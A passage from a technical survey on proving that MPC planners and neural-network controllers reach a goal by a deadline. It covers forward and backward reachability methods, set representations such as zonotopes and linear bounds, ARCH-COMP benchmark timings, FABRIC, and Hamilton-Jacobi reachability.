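| Terms in the gradient for the first action | 75 | 31,158, divided by a sum of 486 |
| Start set | Each coordinate within 0.00001 m of −1 m, at rest and level | Cart position from −0.0101 to −0.0100 m, one pole angle, at rest |
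| Computing time on one core | 4,237 s | 19,570 s |

Le and colleagues report that verification would have been impossible without shrink wrapping. Even with it, the start sets are tiny. Covering a one-centimeter-wide square of starting positions with boxes the size of the quadcopter's start set would take 250,000 runs, or about 34 years on one core. Larger boxes might work, and the runs could be done in parallel, but a one-centimeter square is still far too small to be useful in practice.

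The dynamics in both tests are also known equations. Le and colleagues write that more complex dynamics, such as models fitted to data, will need new techniques. They recommend designing the planner to be easier to verify, with a shorter horizon, fewer cost terms and fewer gradient steps.

Other researchers study how far an optimizer can be from a solution when it stops. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park and colleagues, 2024) encodes each iteration exactly for linear and quadratic problems, then searches a given family of problems for the one that leaves the largest residual after K iterations. The residual is how much the last iteration changed the answer, suitably scaled, and it is zero at a solution. The method can handle tens of iterations, but *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization* (Ranjan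 and Stellato, 2024) had already proved that this kind of verification is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every case. The result concerns a single planning problem. To use it in a proof of arrival, a verifier would have to convert the residual into a bound on the error in the action, then include that error in the disturbance.

### A neural network in place of the planner

Engineers can also train a neural network to do the planner's job, then verify the network. A network is an explicit formula, and tools for bounding its output already exist. The resulting proof doesn't apply to the system with the original planner in control, even if the planner and network agree closely on test data.

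In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues replace the planner with a neural network controller. They connect the controller to a neural network model of the system, simulate several steps ahead, and train the controller to reduce the cost that an MPC planner would minimize. To verify arrival, they compute the possible next states at each step, remove those inside the goal, and continue with the rest. When no states are left, every run has arrived, and the number of steps taken is a valid deadline. This method also handles runs that arrive at different times, which a single check at one step can't do.

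The number of pieces in the exact set of next states can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so Dutta and colleagues enclose the set in a single region with flat faces. On seven test systems with two to four state variables, computing the reachable sets took from 7.5 seconds to 63 minutes. The proofs apply to a neural-network model of each system, which they fitted to simulated data, and do not account for the model's error.

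In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) train a controller network using a learned model, then compute where the system could go if the model is wrong by up to three standard deviations of its errors on validation data. Larger errors can occur, so this limit is only an estimate. They check whether the system could collide with an obstacle, but not whether it reaches its goal. All nine controllers they trained for a simulated ground robot could hit an obstacle from some starting positions, even though the training had penalized collisions. The method can also find which starting positions are safe, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

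A guarantee for the planner can carry over to the network if the difference between their actions has a known bound. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the largest difference by encoding both controllers in one mixed-integer problem. This works for ReLU networks and for planners that solve quadratic problems. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that a small difference does not in general guarantee that the system remains stable or respects its constraints, so the planner's own guarantee must have room for the error.

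In the one-dimensional example, an error in the action has the same effect as a disturbance, so every run from [4, 5] still arrives by step 5 if the network's action is always within 0.1 of the planner's. If the action can be off by 0.2, some runs can miss that deadline.

Alsmeier and colleagues therefore choose the allowed error ε first and design a planner that tolerates it. They then train the network on a dense grid of states, so that every state is close to one where they know the planner's action. If the network's error at the training states is at most ε_D, its error anywhere else is at most

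ε_D + (L_planner + L_network) × distance to the nearest training state,

where each L limits how fast that controller's action can change as the state changes. For a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, they set ε = 0.05 and ε_D = 0.01. The two values of L were 3.15 and 3.5, so every state had to be within 0.006 of a training state, which took 6,417,883 of them. Halving that distance would take about 16 times as many with four state variables, and about 4,000 times as many with twelve.

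The guarantee also depends on an estimate of the planner's L, based on how fast its action changed at 10,000 states. The true value could be higher, since the action may change faster between those states. Each state's nearest training state must also lie in the same smooth region of the planner's law, which a dense grid doesn't ensure. In 16,000 test evaluations, the largest error was 0.0009, far below the allowed 0.05. As with the suspension, the transferred guarantee covers stability and constraints, not a deadline.

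### Planners that search at random

The cross-entropy method and similar planners don't fit either of the first two approaches. The best of 300 random candidates is almost never an exact optimum, so the KKT conditions don't describe it. A verifier that includes the sampling in the system's dynamics would have to treat the random numbers as disturbances. In the worst case, all 300 candidates are bad and the planner could take almost any action, so the claim that every run arrives by the deadline is false.

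Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the planner an ordinary function of the state, but a very complicated one. Its action depends on which candidates score best in each state. If it keeps the best 30 of 300, there are about 10⁴¹ possible selections in each round. A tree search that tries every sequence of a few discrete actions has a similar problem, even though it uses no randomness. With four actions and ten steps, the verifier has to compare about a million sequences. Monte Carlo tree search explores only part of the tree, often at random, so the verifier has to handle both the randomness and the large number of cases.

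In simple cases, a verifier can still bound the probability of missing the deadline. Suppose the planner in the one-dimensional example draws 300 actions uniformly from [−1, 1] at each step and takes the best. The chance that none is within 0.1 of the ideal action is at most 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 million. A run arrives by step 5 unless this happens at one of the steps, so the chance of missing the deadline is at most about 1 in a million. The bound weakens quickly as the planner has more numbers to choose. If two numbers must both be within 0.1 of their ideal values, the chance that no candidate qualifies can be as high as 47%. For a plan of 25 actions, the bound is so close to 100% that it is useless.

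Verifying the plan that the planner has chosen is much easier than verifying the planner itself. The plan is only a list of actions, and how the planner found it doesn't matter. The verifier computes every state that the plan could lead to from the current state, given the allowed disturbances, and checks whether the system reaches the goal by the deadline. The result holds only for that plan and that state, so the controller has to repeat the check as it runs.

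Engineers can cover a whole start set by dividing it into small cells and verifying one plan for each cell in advance. The controller follows the stored plan unless the random search finds another that passes the same check and arrives no later. Every run then meets the deadline, even if the search never finds such a plan. The stored plans are hard to find, and they also need feedback rules when disturbances are large.

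### Finishing the calculation in time

All of these methods assume that the planner produces its action before the system needs it. In the one-dimensional example, if the system takes no action on a step when the planner is late, a run that starts at 5 and gets no action on its first step is still at 1 by step 5, so it misses the deadline.

Most optimizers have a setting for the maximum number of iterations, but this only makes them stop, perhaps without a usable answer. *EIQP* (2025) defines a stricter requirement, an *execution-time certificate*, which guarantees that the algorithm will either return a solution within a stated accuracy or detect that no solution exists before the next sampling time. Some algorithms have a proven limit on their iterations. Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) give one in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, for quadratic problems whose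 only constraints are upper and lower limits on each variable. Its iteration limit grows with the square root of the problem's size, and it is five times as fast as their earlier method with the same guarantee.

The optimizer is only one part of the control loop. In tests of a camera mount, *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) reports that the optimizer took at most 2.8 milliseconds. But the whole loop, including measurement and communication, took up to 44 milliseconds and exceeded its 10-millisecond limit in 100 of 12,588 steps.

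Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC...*, analyze a planner that must replan every 2,000 microseconds on a 29-gram drone. Their optimizer keeps a list of the constraints it treats as equalities, and adds or removes constraints until the plan is optimal. For a linear model, the state space divides into finitely many regions, and the optimizer goes through the same sequence of lists from every state in a region. In principle, it is therefore enough to time the optimizer from one state per region on the drone's own processor.

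Wikner and colleagues timed 1,179,415 states this way and found some that took too long. An equally large random sample missed the worst case and could have made the planner look fast enough. For a smaller set of states, based on recorded flights with a margin added, the worst time was 1,375 microseconds. The proof is incomplete because they relaxed some of the formal assumptions about the processor and ignored its limited numerical precision.

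A set based on past flights may also omit states the drone could reach in future. A proof of arrival needs a timing analysis that covers every state the closed loop can reach before the deadline. The verifier can cover these states one step at a time. It checks that the planner finishes on time from every state possible at the current step, then uses the planner's actions to compute the states possible at the next step.

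## Propagating sets of states forward to the goal

The step-by-step calculation that checks whether a planner always finishes on time can also check whether it always reaches the goal. *Forward reachability analysis* begins with the start set and computes a set that contains every state possible at step 1, then does the same for each later step up to the deadline. If one of these sets lies inside the goal, every run is in the goal at that step, which proves that the planner always reaches the goal by the deadline.

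The method works for any controller whose actions a verifier can bound, such as a piecewise-affine law, a neural network, or an optimizer whose iterations are part of the dynamics, as in Le and colleagues' method.

### The algorithm and what its output proves

Write Xk for the true set of states possible at step k, and X̂k for the set the verifier computes. The verifier does the following:

1. It sets X̂0 equal to the start set X0.
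2. It encloses the controller's outputs over X̂k, which gives a set containing every action the controller could choose there.
3. It pushes the states and actions through the dynamics, with every allowed disturbance, and encloses the result in a new set X̂k+1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until k = T, and compares each set with the goal set G.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the standard proof that propagating approximate sets is sound. The first set is exact. If the approximate set X̂k contains the exact set Xk, then X̂k+1 contains every state that can follow from X̂k, and therefore every state that can follow from Xk. So every reachable state is included, though the approximate sets may also contain unreachable ones.

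Physical systems move continuously, while a digital controller usually measures the state at fixed intervals and holds its action constant in between, an arrangement called *sample-and-hold*. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues handle this by adding the action to the state as an extra variable that stays constant during the interval. They propagate the enlarged state to the next measurement, then drop the extra variable. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between controller and dynamics in the same way.

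In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, the sets are simple enough to compute exactly:

| Step | States possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | [4, 5] |
| 1 | [2.9, 4.1] |
| 2 | [1.8, 3.2] |
| 3 | [0.7, 2.3] |
| 4 | [−0.1, 1.4] |
| 5 | [−0.1, 0.5] |

The set at step 5 lies inside G = [−0.5, 0.5], so every run arrives by T = 5.

If the deadline were T = 3, the same table would prove that no run can reach G in time, because none of the sets up to step 3 intersects G. This also holds for over-approximations, because if the larger set misses G, so does the true one.

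Partial overlap between the propagated set and G does not establish whether the property is true. At step 4 the set overlaps G, but the property is false for T = 4, because a run from 5 with a constant disturbance of +0.1 is at 1.4. The property can also be true when the sets only partly overlap, as with the cruder controller that always applies −1. When the propagated sets are over-approximations, the overlapping part may not contain any state the system can reach.

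Inclusion at one common step is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses it as the test for arrival and reports "inconclusive" when the test fails. Finding one bad run is usually an easier way to show that a controller fails. The verification tool CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachable sets, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors.

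### How a correct calculation can fail to prove a true property

Plain *interval arithmetic* is the simplest way to carry out the algorithm. It stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity and adds two quantities by adding their limits.

In the example, this gives the exact sets up to step 3, because the planner applies −1 everywhere in them. At step 3, x lies in [0.7, 2.3]. The planner applies −x below 1 and −1 above it, so u lies in [−1, −0.7]. Adding these intervals and the disturbance gives

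[0.7 − 1 − 0.1, 2.3 − 0.7 + 0.1] = [−0.4, 1.7].

The upper limit combines x = 2.3 with u = −0.7, but the planner applies −0.7 only when x = 0.7. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so it includes combinations that never occur. At the next step u lies in [−1, 0.4], and the result is [−1.5, 2.2], which isn't inside G, so the proof fails.

A later deadline doesn't help, because from then on u can be anything in [−1, 1] and the interval grows by 1.1 in each direction at every step. Meanwhile, the true set shrinks to [−0.1, 0.1] at step 6.

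The problem is serious for feedback controllers in general, because they are designed to make the action depend on the state. A calculation that loses this dependence treats every action in a range as possible at every state, including the worst one, so a controller that corrects errors appears to add to them.

### Representations that keep the dependence

A *zonotope* is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1. In the example, the states at step 3 are 1.5 + 0.8a, where a is such an unknown. The verifier then encloses the planner's action between two parallel lines:

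u = −0.1875x − 0.69 ± 0.12 (the last two numbers rounded).

Since this formula contains x, adding u to x gives 0.8125x − 0.69 ± 0.12, and the verifier no longer pairs the largest state with the weakest action. The strip is wider than necessary in places, so the sets are still slightly too large, but the proof succeeds.

Zonotopes keep linear dependence, including dependence between different state variables, which matters when the set rotates. If a system rotates a square set by 45 degrees at each step and the verifier encloses it in a new upright box each time, the box's sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After one full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. A zonotope does not grow this way, because the verifier rotates its vectors instead of enclosing it in a new box. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello,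 Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives the unknowns permanent labels, so that the controller's formula and the system's formula can refer to the same unknown.

Another approach is to compute *linear bounds* on a neural network, as in the algorithm CROWN and its successors. For each neuron, the verifier finds one line that is never above the neuron's output and another that is never below it. Combining these lines through the layers gives a lower and an upper bound on the whole network, each a linear function of the network's input. The two lines can have different slopes, unlike the edges of the zonotope's strip. In the example at step 3, suitable bounds are

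−x ≤ u ≤ −0.1875x − 0.56875.

Adding x gives 0 ≤ x + u ≤ 1.3, and adding the disturbance gives [−0.1, 1.4], which is exact. The next step is exact too:

| Step | Exact | Intervals | Zonotope (rounded outward) | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | [0.7, 2.3] | [0.7, 2.3] | [0.7, 2.3] | [0.7, 2.3] |
| 4 | [−0.1, 1.4] | [−0.4, 1.7] | [−0.35, 1.4] | [−0.1, 1.4] |
| 5 | [−0.1, 0.5] | [−1.5, 2.2] | [−0.41, 0.5] | [−0.1, 0.5] |
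| Proves arrival by step 5? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies linear bounds to the controller and dynamics as a single function from one state to the next. This keeps the dependence between x and u within a step. But if the verifier then stores the result as a box, it loses the dependence between state variables, and between one step and the next. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, uses boxes by default because they take little computation. When the check fails, it recomputes the sets that caused the failure with bounds that are linear in the starting state and all the disturbances so far.

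Linear formulas represent curved sets poorly. A *polynomial zonotope* also allows products and powers of the unknowns. For example, it can exactly represent the curve of points (a, a²), with a between −1 and 1, using one unknown. Any ordinary zonotope that contains this curve must also contain the area between the curve and the line joining its ends. Kochdumper and colleagues replace each neuron's output with a quadratic formula and add a bound on the error. They then combine the set of actions with the set of states, keeping the unknowns the two share.

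They compared their computing times with the times other teams had published for their own tools. On a simulated unicycle, the computation took 3 seconds with polynomial zonotopes, 93 with JuliaReach and 526 with Sherlock. The tools may have run on different computers, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain the more than hundredfold gap between polynomial zonotopes and Sherlock.

The Taylor models that Le and colleagues use also keep polynomial dependence, but their error intervals have no connection to the state, so they tend to grow quickly. Polynomial zonotopes slow this growth by storing the leftover error as a zonotope.

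Taylor polynomials can also be inaccurate over wide sets. A Taylor polynomial matches a function at one point, and for some functions it is accurate only within a fixed distance of that point, however many terms it has. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval [−1, 1]. The function is smooth there but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| < 0.2. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and adding terms makes it wider. A *Chebyshev* polynomial, which approximates the function over the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

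The same thing happens with smooth switches between control modes, and a sharper switch narrows the set a Taylor polynomial can handle. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev ones changed some results from "unknown" to "proven". For systems whose equations are already polynomials, the two methods give identical results.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) avoids approximation for ReLU networks by representing the exact set, but the description of that set grows with the number of unstable ReLUs, meaning those whose input could be either positive or negative. Larger start sets, larger networks and later deadlines all add unstable ReLUs, so the method also has a version that limits the size of the description and over-approximates the rest.

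### Splitting sets, and removing runs that have arrived

Splitting the start set into smaller cells usually gives tighter enclosures, and it allows different cells to reach the goal at different steps, as the two halves of the crude controller's start set do. Splitting can also disprove a property. In the example with ε = 0.1, every run that starts in [4.95, 5] is between 0.55 and 1.4 at step 4, which is enough to show that T = 4 is too early.

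But splitting the start set can't reduce the spread that disturbances cause later. Even if the start set is the single point 5, the possible states fill [0.6, 1.4] at step 4. Plain interval arithmetic then gives [−0.5, 0.9] at step 5, so that proof fails however finely the start set is divided.

By splitting later sets, the verifier can show that the controller reaches G. If it cuts the step-3 set at x = 1, interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 1.4] at step 4. Cutting that interval into five pieces, at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, puts all the resulting states inside G at step 5.

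CLIPPER can split sets at any step. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the start set, allowing 96 pieces in each case. Splitting at any step reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 for a unicycle and 1.7 for a rotating rigid body, but took 15 to 25% longer.

A verifier can also remove states that have already arrived, as Dutta and colleagues do. In the example, interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 1.7] at step 4, and only the part above 0.5 still has to reach the goal. Continuing from there leaves:

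- at step 5, [−0.6, −0.5) and (0.5, 1.3]
- at step 6, [−0.6, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.9]
- at step 7, nothing.

So interval arithmetic can prove arrival after all, but by step 7 instead of step 5.

The main drawback of splitting is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it did for Alsmeier and colleagues' grid of training states.

### Two arrival tasks in the ARCH competition

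Each year, researchers compare verification tools on shared problems at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results for systems with neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the system.
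- JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models of the system.
- immrax uses linear bounds on the network, with intervals or other flat-sided sets for the states.

Two of the benchmarks are arrival problems with small networks. In the first, TORA, a cart on a spring carries a rotating weight, and the controller influences the cart by turning the weight. The start set is:

- cart position from −0.77 to −0.75
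- cart velocity from −0.45 to −0.43
- weight angle from 0.51 to 0.54
- angular velocity from −0.30 to −0.28.

Within 5 seconds, the cart must reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. The controller acts every half-second. The network has two versions, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The deadline is tight. If the weight had no effect, a cart starting at the center of the start set would be at 0.206 after 5 seconds, just outside the goal.

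The second problem is a unicycle, a simple model of a car. An MPC planner served as the teacher for its network, which has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The car starts with x between 9.5 and 9.55, y between −4.5 and −4.45, heading between 2.1 and 2.11 radians, and speed between 1.5 and 1.51. Within 10 seconds, or 50 control steps, it must satisfy all of these at once:

- x within 0.6 of zero
- y within 0.2 of zero
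- heading within 0.06 of zero
- speed within 0.3 of zero.

The table gives the time, in seconds, that each tool took to prove arrival. The 2025 figures come from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same benchmarks and hardware.

| Tool | TORA, tanh network: 2025 | 2026 | TORA, sigmoid network: 2025 | 2026 | Unicycle: 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
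| CORA | 3.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| immrax | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | No result | No result |
| JuliaReach | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| NNV | 63.5 | Did not enter | 118.3 | Did not enter | Not proved | Did not enter |

Every tool proved arrival for both TORA networks. NNV was the slowest and had to divide the start set into 768 cells for one network and 384 for the other. Three tools proved arrival for the unicycle in both years. In simulations, the unicycle reaches the goal only at the last moment, so the computed sets have to be very tight. JuliaReach split the start set into 21 boxes and evaluated the final set at exactly 10 seconds, because the set covering the whole last time interval is larger.

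JuliaReach became faster after its developers reorganized its code, but the returning tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties in both years.

These proofs are far faster than Le and colleagues' verification of an optimizer, which took more than an hour for a much smaller start set. But they apply to the unicycle's network, not the MPC planner used to train it. The start sets are also still small. Covering a 1-by-1 square of positions, with headings and speeds that each vary by 0.1, would take 40,000 boxes the size of the unicycle's start set. At 7 seconds per box, that would take about 78 hours on the same computer, assuming the controller reaches the goal from all of them.

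Other arrival tasks in the competition are harder. A quadrotor with 12 state variables must reach a band of altitudes and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 subsets and 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after making each of the six uncertain starting ranges 100 times narrower. In another task, a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds must settle a pole balanced on a cart within 8 seconds. Only CORA proved this, and only with each starting range reduced to 40% of its intended width.

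How engineers train the network can matter as much as how they verify it. In a navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region at 6 seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained on individual states, as is usual, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

### The same network in a different closed loop

immrax's times are not directly comparable with the others, because it verifies a different closed loop. It assumes that the network updates its action continuously, while the benchmarks specify sample-and-hold control. This can change the answer. In a pendulum benchmark, the angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for sample-and-hold control, but immrax found a run that violates it under continuous control. Neither result is wrong.

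Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps can also change the verification result. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on versions of the benchmarks that use *forward Euler* steps, in which each variable keeps changing at its current rate until the next step. They report that the pendulum requirement and both TORA arrival requirements are false in these versions.

In TORA, the discretized cart never reaches the goal, whatever the controller does. Without the weight, the cart's true position and velocity would trace a circle of constant radius around zero. A forward Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies that radius by √1.25, or about 1.12, and the weight can reduce it by at most 0.05 per step. At steps 0 and 1, the cart is on the wrong side of the circle to be in the goal. Every run starts with a radius of at least 0.86, so from step 2 onwards the radius is above 0.97, while every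 point in the goal is within 0.93 of zero.

The unicycle's requirement still holds after this change. CLIPPER proved it in 79 seconds and CORA in 13, while two older tools that use mixed-integer programming took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA was faster than CLIPPER because the set rotates as the car turns, and zonotopes handle rotation better than boxes do.

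A proof about discrete steps can be extended to the continuous system if the verifier bounds the difference between the two. Xie and Alanwar explain that the verifier can add this bound to the set at every step, like another disturbance. The enlarged sets then contain the system's states at the sampling times, which is enough to prove that it reaches the goal. Proving that it also avoids an obstacle requires a further bound on its motion between those times.

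The unicycle benchmark includes an error of up to 0.0001 in the car's acceleration, which JuliaReach models as an unknown constant. Its proof therefore doesn't cover an error that changes during the run. The difference may not matter for an error this small, but the property to be proved allows any sequence of disturbances within the bound.

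## Working backward from the goal

*Backward reachability analysis* starts at the goal and finds the states that lead into it in one step, then in two, and so on up to the deadline. Together, these are all the states from which the controller meets the deadline, so the property holds if they include the whole start set. If engineers later enlarge the start set, the verifier can check it against the same result, whereas a forward calculation covers only one start set and would have to be repeated.

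### One step back, then another

Let S0 be the goal set G. The next sets follow from this rule:

**S(k+1) = G, together with every state x whose possible next states f(x, π(x), w) all lie in S(k).**

A state outside G meets a deadline of k + 1 steps exactly when all its possible next states meet a deadline of k. Each Sk is therefore the set of states from which every run enters G within k steps.

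This rule also handles runs that arrive at different times. For the cruder controller that always applies −1, with no disturbance, S4 is [−0.5, 4.5] and S5 is [−0.5, 5.5]. The start set [4, 5] lies inside S5, which proves arrival by step 5 without splitting the start set.

For the one-dimensional planner with disturbances of up to 0.1, the sets are:

| Steps allowed | Planner always arrives from | Planner may arrive from |
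|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 1 | [−1.4, 1.4] | [−1.6, 1.6] |
| 2 | [−2.3, 2.3] | [−2.7, 2.7] |
| 3 | [−3.2, 3.2] | [−3.8, 3.8] |
| 4 | [−4.1, 4.1] | [−4.9, 4.9] |
| 5 | [−5, 5] | [−6, 6] |

The middle column shows the *must-reach set*, which a proof of arrival requires. The right-hand column shows the *may-reach set*, from which the system arrives under at least one sequence of disturbances.

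The set of states from which *some* controller could guarantee arrival within five steps is also [−5, 5], because no allowed action makes more than 0.9 of progress per step against the worst disturbance. A controller that never moves more than half a unit per step always arrives within five steps only from [−2.5, 2.5]. It fails from all of [4, 5], even though another controller could guarantee arrival from there.

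Confusing must-reach and may-reach sets can make a proof wrong. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) defined only must-reach sets in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, and used them for obstacles too. A must-reach set leaves out states from which the system hits an obstacle under some disturbances but not others. Their later FABRIC paper uses must-reach sets for goals and may-reach sets for obstacles.

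### Why the sets must be too small, and why networks make this hard

A backward set used to prove arrival must be an *under-approximation*, meaning that it lies inside the true must-reach set, whereas a forward set must err on the large side to be safe. A verifier that used the four-step may-reach set, [−4.9, 4.9], would wrongly accept a start at 4.9, from which a constant disturbance of +0.1 gives the run 4.9, 4.0, 3.1, 2.2, 1.3. An under-approximation at one step is still a valid target for the step before, because shrinking the target cannot enlarge its must-reach set.

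When the controller is a neural network, finding these sets requires working out which states make the network output a given action. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so its output doesn't determine its input, and many separate regions of states can lead to the same action. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, like the one in the competition's unicycle problem, can divide the state space into up to 2.6 billion regions, each with its own linear formula.

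A forward verifier usually needs to consider few of these regions, because it starts from a small set of states over which most ReLUs are always on or always off. A backward verifier has to start with the system's whole operating range, because it hasn't yet located the relevant states.

### FABRIC: propose a set, then check it forward

In FABRIC, Akinwande and colleagues first compute a box that contains the may-reach set, which avoids an exact inversion. For each state variable, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest and largest values from which some disturbance could carry the system into the target. Because the bounds on the network and dynamics are loose at first, the method repeats the calculation up to ten times, each time using the latest box as its operating range. In tests over five backward steps, the final boxes were more than 40 times smaller than an earlier tool's for a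 unicycle, and more than 2,900 times smaller for a rotating aircraft with six state variables.

The must-reach set lies somewhere inside this box. FABRIC has three ways to propose a smaller box that might lie entirely within it:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its center.
- CRISP samples states, keeps those whose possible next states all lie in the target, and fits the largest box it can inside their convex hull.
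- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the failing samples. This suits sets with holes, but needs many yes/no variables.

An ordinary forward calculation then checks the proposed box. If every state in the box leads into the target, the box is a valid under-approximation. Sampling is used only to propose the box, so it doesn't affect the soundness of the proof. In the one-dimensional example, SHARP would start from [−1.6, 1.6] and could shrink it to [−1.4, 1.4].

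BURNS, the earlier tool for this task, found no usable set for the unicycle or the aircraft, while all three new methods found one for each. But for the unicycle, the largest certified sets from which the car is certain to be in the goal five steps later had only 1.6% to 3.4% of the goal's volume. Part of the loss is probably due to conservatism, since axis-aligned boxes fit slanted sets badly.

FABRIC therefore uses backward analysis only for the end of a run. It divides the T steps into F forward and B backward steps. If the forward set after F steps lies inside the certified set for B steps before the goal, every run reaches the goal. In the one-dimensional example, the possible states after three steps are [0.7, 2.3], which lies inside the two-step must-reach set [−2.3, 2.3]. Plain interval arithmetic is exact for those three steps, so it could supply the forward part of this proof.

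The proofs in the main tests cover networks trained to imitate an MPC planner, in three sizes per problem.

| Problem | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

FABRIC was 4 to 8 times as fast on the unicycle but slower on the other two. A single forward run can also check for collisions, whereas FABRIC needs a second run with may-reach sets. When both runs are counted, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle.

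Forward methods have since improved by more than that. On the competition's unicycle problem, CLIPPER, from Akinwande and colleagues, is about 50 times as fast as the forward method used in FABRIC's tests. The two advances could be combined, because any sound forward method can check FABRIC's proposals.

### A value function whose sign gives the answer

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* stores a number for each state instead of a set. Let ℓ(x) be positive inside the goal and negative outside, such as 0.5 − |x| in the example. The recursion starts from V0(x) = ℓ(x) and continues with

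**V(k+1)(x) = max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(k)(f(x, u, w)) }.**

The minimum selects the worst disturbance for each action, and the outer ℓ(x) accounts for states already in the goal. If VT(x) is positive, some controller can guarantee arrival from x within T steps.

Without the outer ℓ(x), the recursion would describe being in the goal at exactly step T. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls the states from which the system reaches a target at an exact time a backward reachable *set*, and those from which it arrives within a time limit a backward reachable *tube*. Many papers use both terms for unsafe targets, which the disturbance pushes the system into while the controller resists. When the target is a goal, the controller drives the system toward it against the disturbance.

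To verify a given controller, it is enough to replace the choice of u with π(x):

**V(k+1)(x) = max{ ℓ(x), min over w of V(k)(f(x, π(x), w)) }.**

In the example, the five-step value at x = 4.8 is 0.2 for the planner, because even its worst run gets 0.2 inside the edge of the goal. For the timid controller, the value is −2.3. The best possible controller also scores 0.2, so the timid controller fails from that state because of how it acts, not because the task is impossible.

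At x = 5 the planner's value is zero. Its worst run just touches the edge of the goal, which counts as arrival here because G includes its edge. In continuous time, where the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, a value of zero doesn't guarantee arrival. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, correct earlier theorems in which a zero value was sufficient. In their counterexample, the target is a single point. The controller can get arbitrarily close to that point, so the value is zero, but the disturbance can always prevent an exact hit. They show that the target should exclude its boundary and the value should be strictly positive. They also require that the effects of the allowed disturbances form a convex set. They don't expect these details to matter much in practice, but a formal proof has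 to account for them.

The usual way to compute V is on a grid, which can represent sets of any shape. The cost depends mainly on the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, a grid has:

- 10⁶ points for three variables
- 10¹² points for six variables
- 10²⁴ points for twelve variables.

At four bytes per number, one copy of the six-variable grid takes 4 terabytes. A computer that updates a billion points per second would need 17 minutes for each step of the recursion. With twelve variables, each step would take about 32 million years.

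A grid also gives only approximate values between its points. A strict proof has to bound this error and require the value to exceed that bound, not just zero.

### When the controller misjudges the state

So far the controller has known the state exactly. A robot usually estimates it, often from camera images, and acts on the estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle this with a method called RoVer-CoRe. If the estimate is x + e, with a bound on the error e, the closed loop is

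x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k) + e(k)), w(k)).

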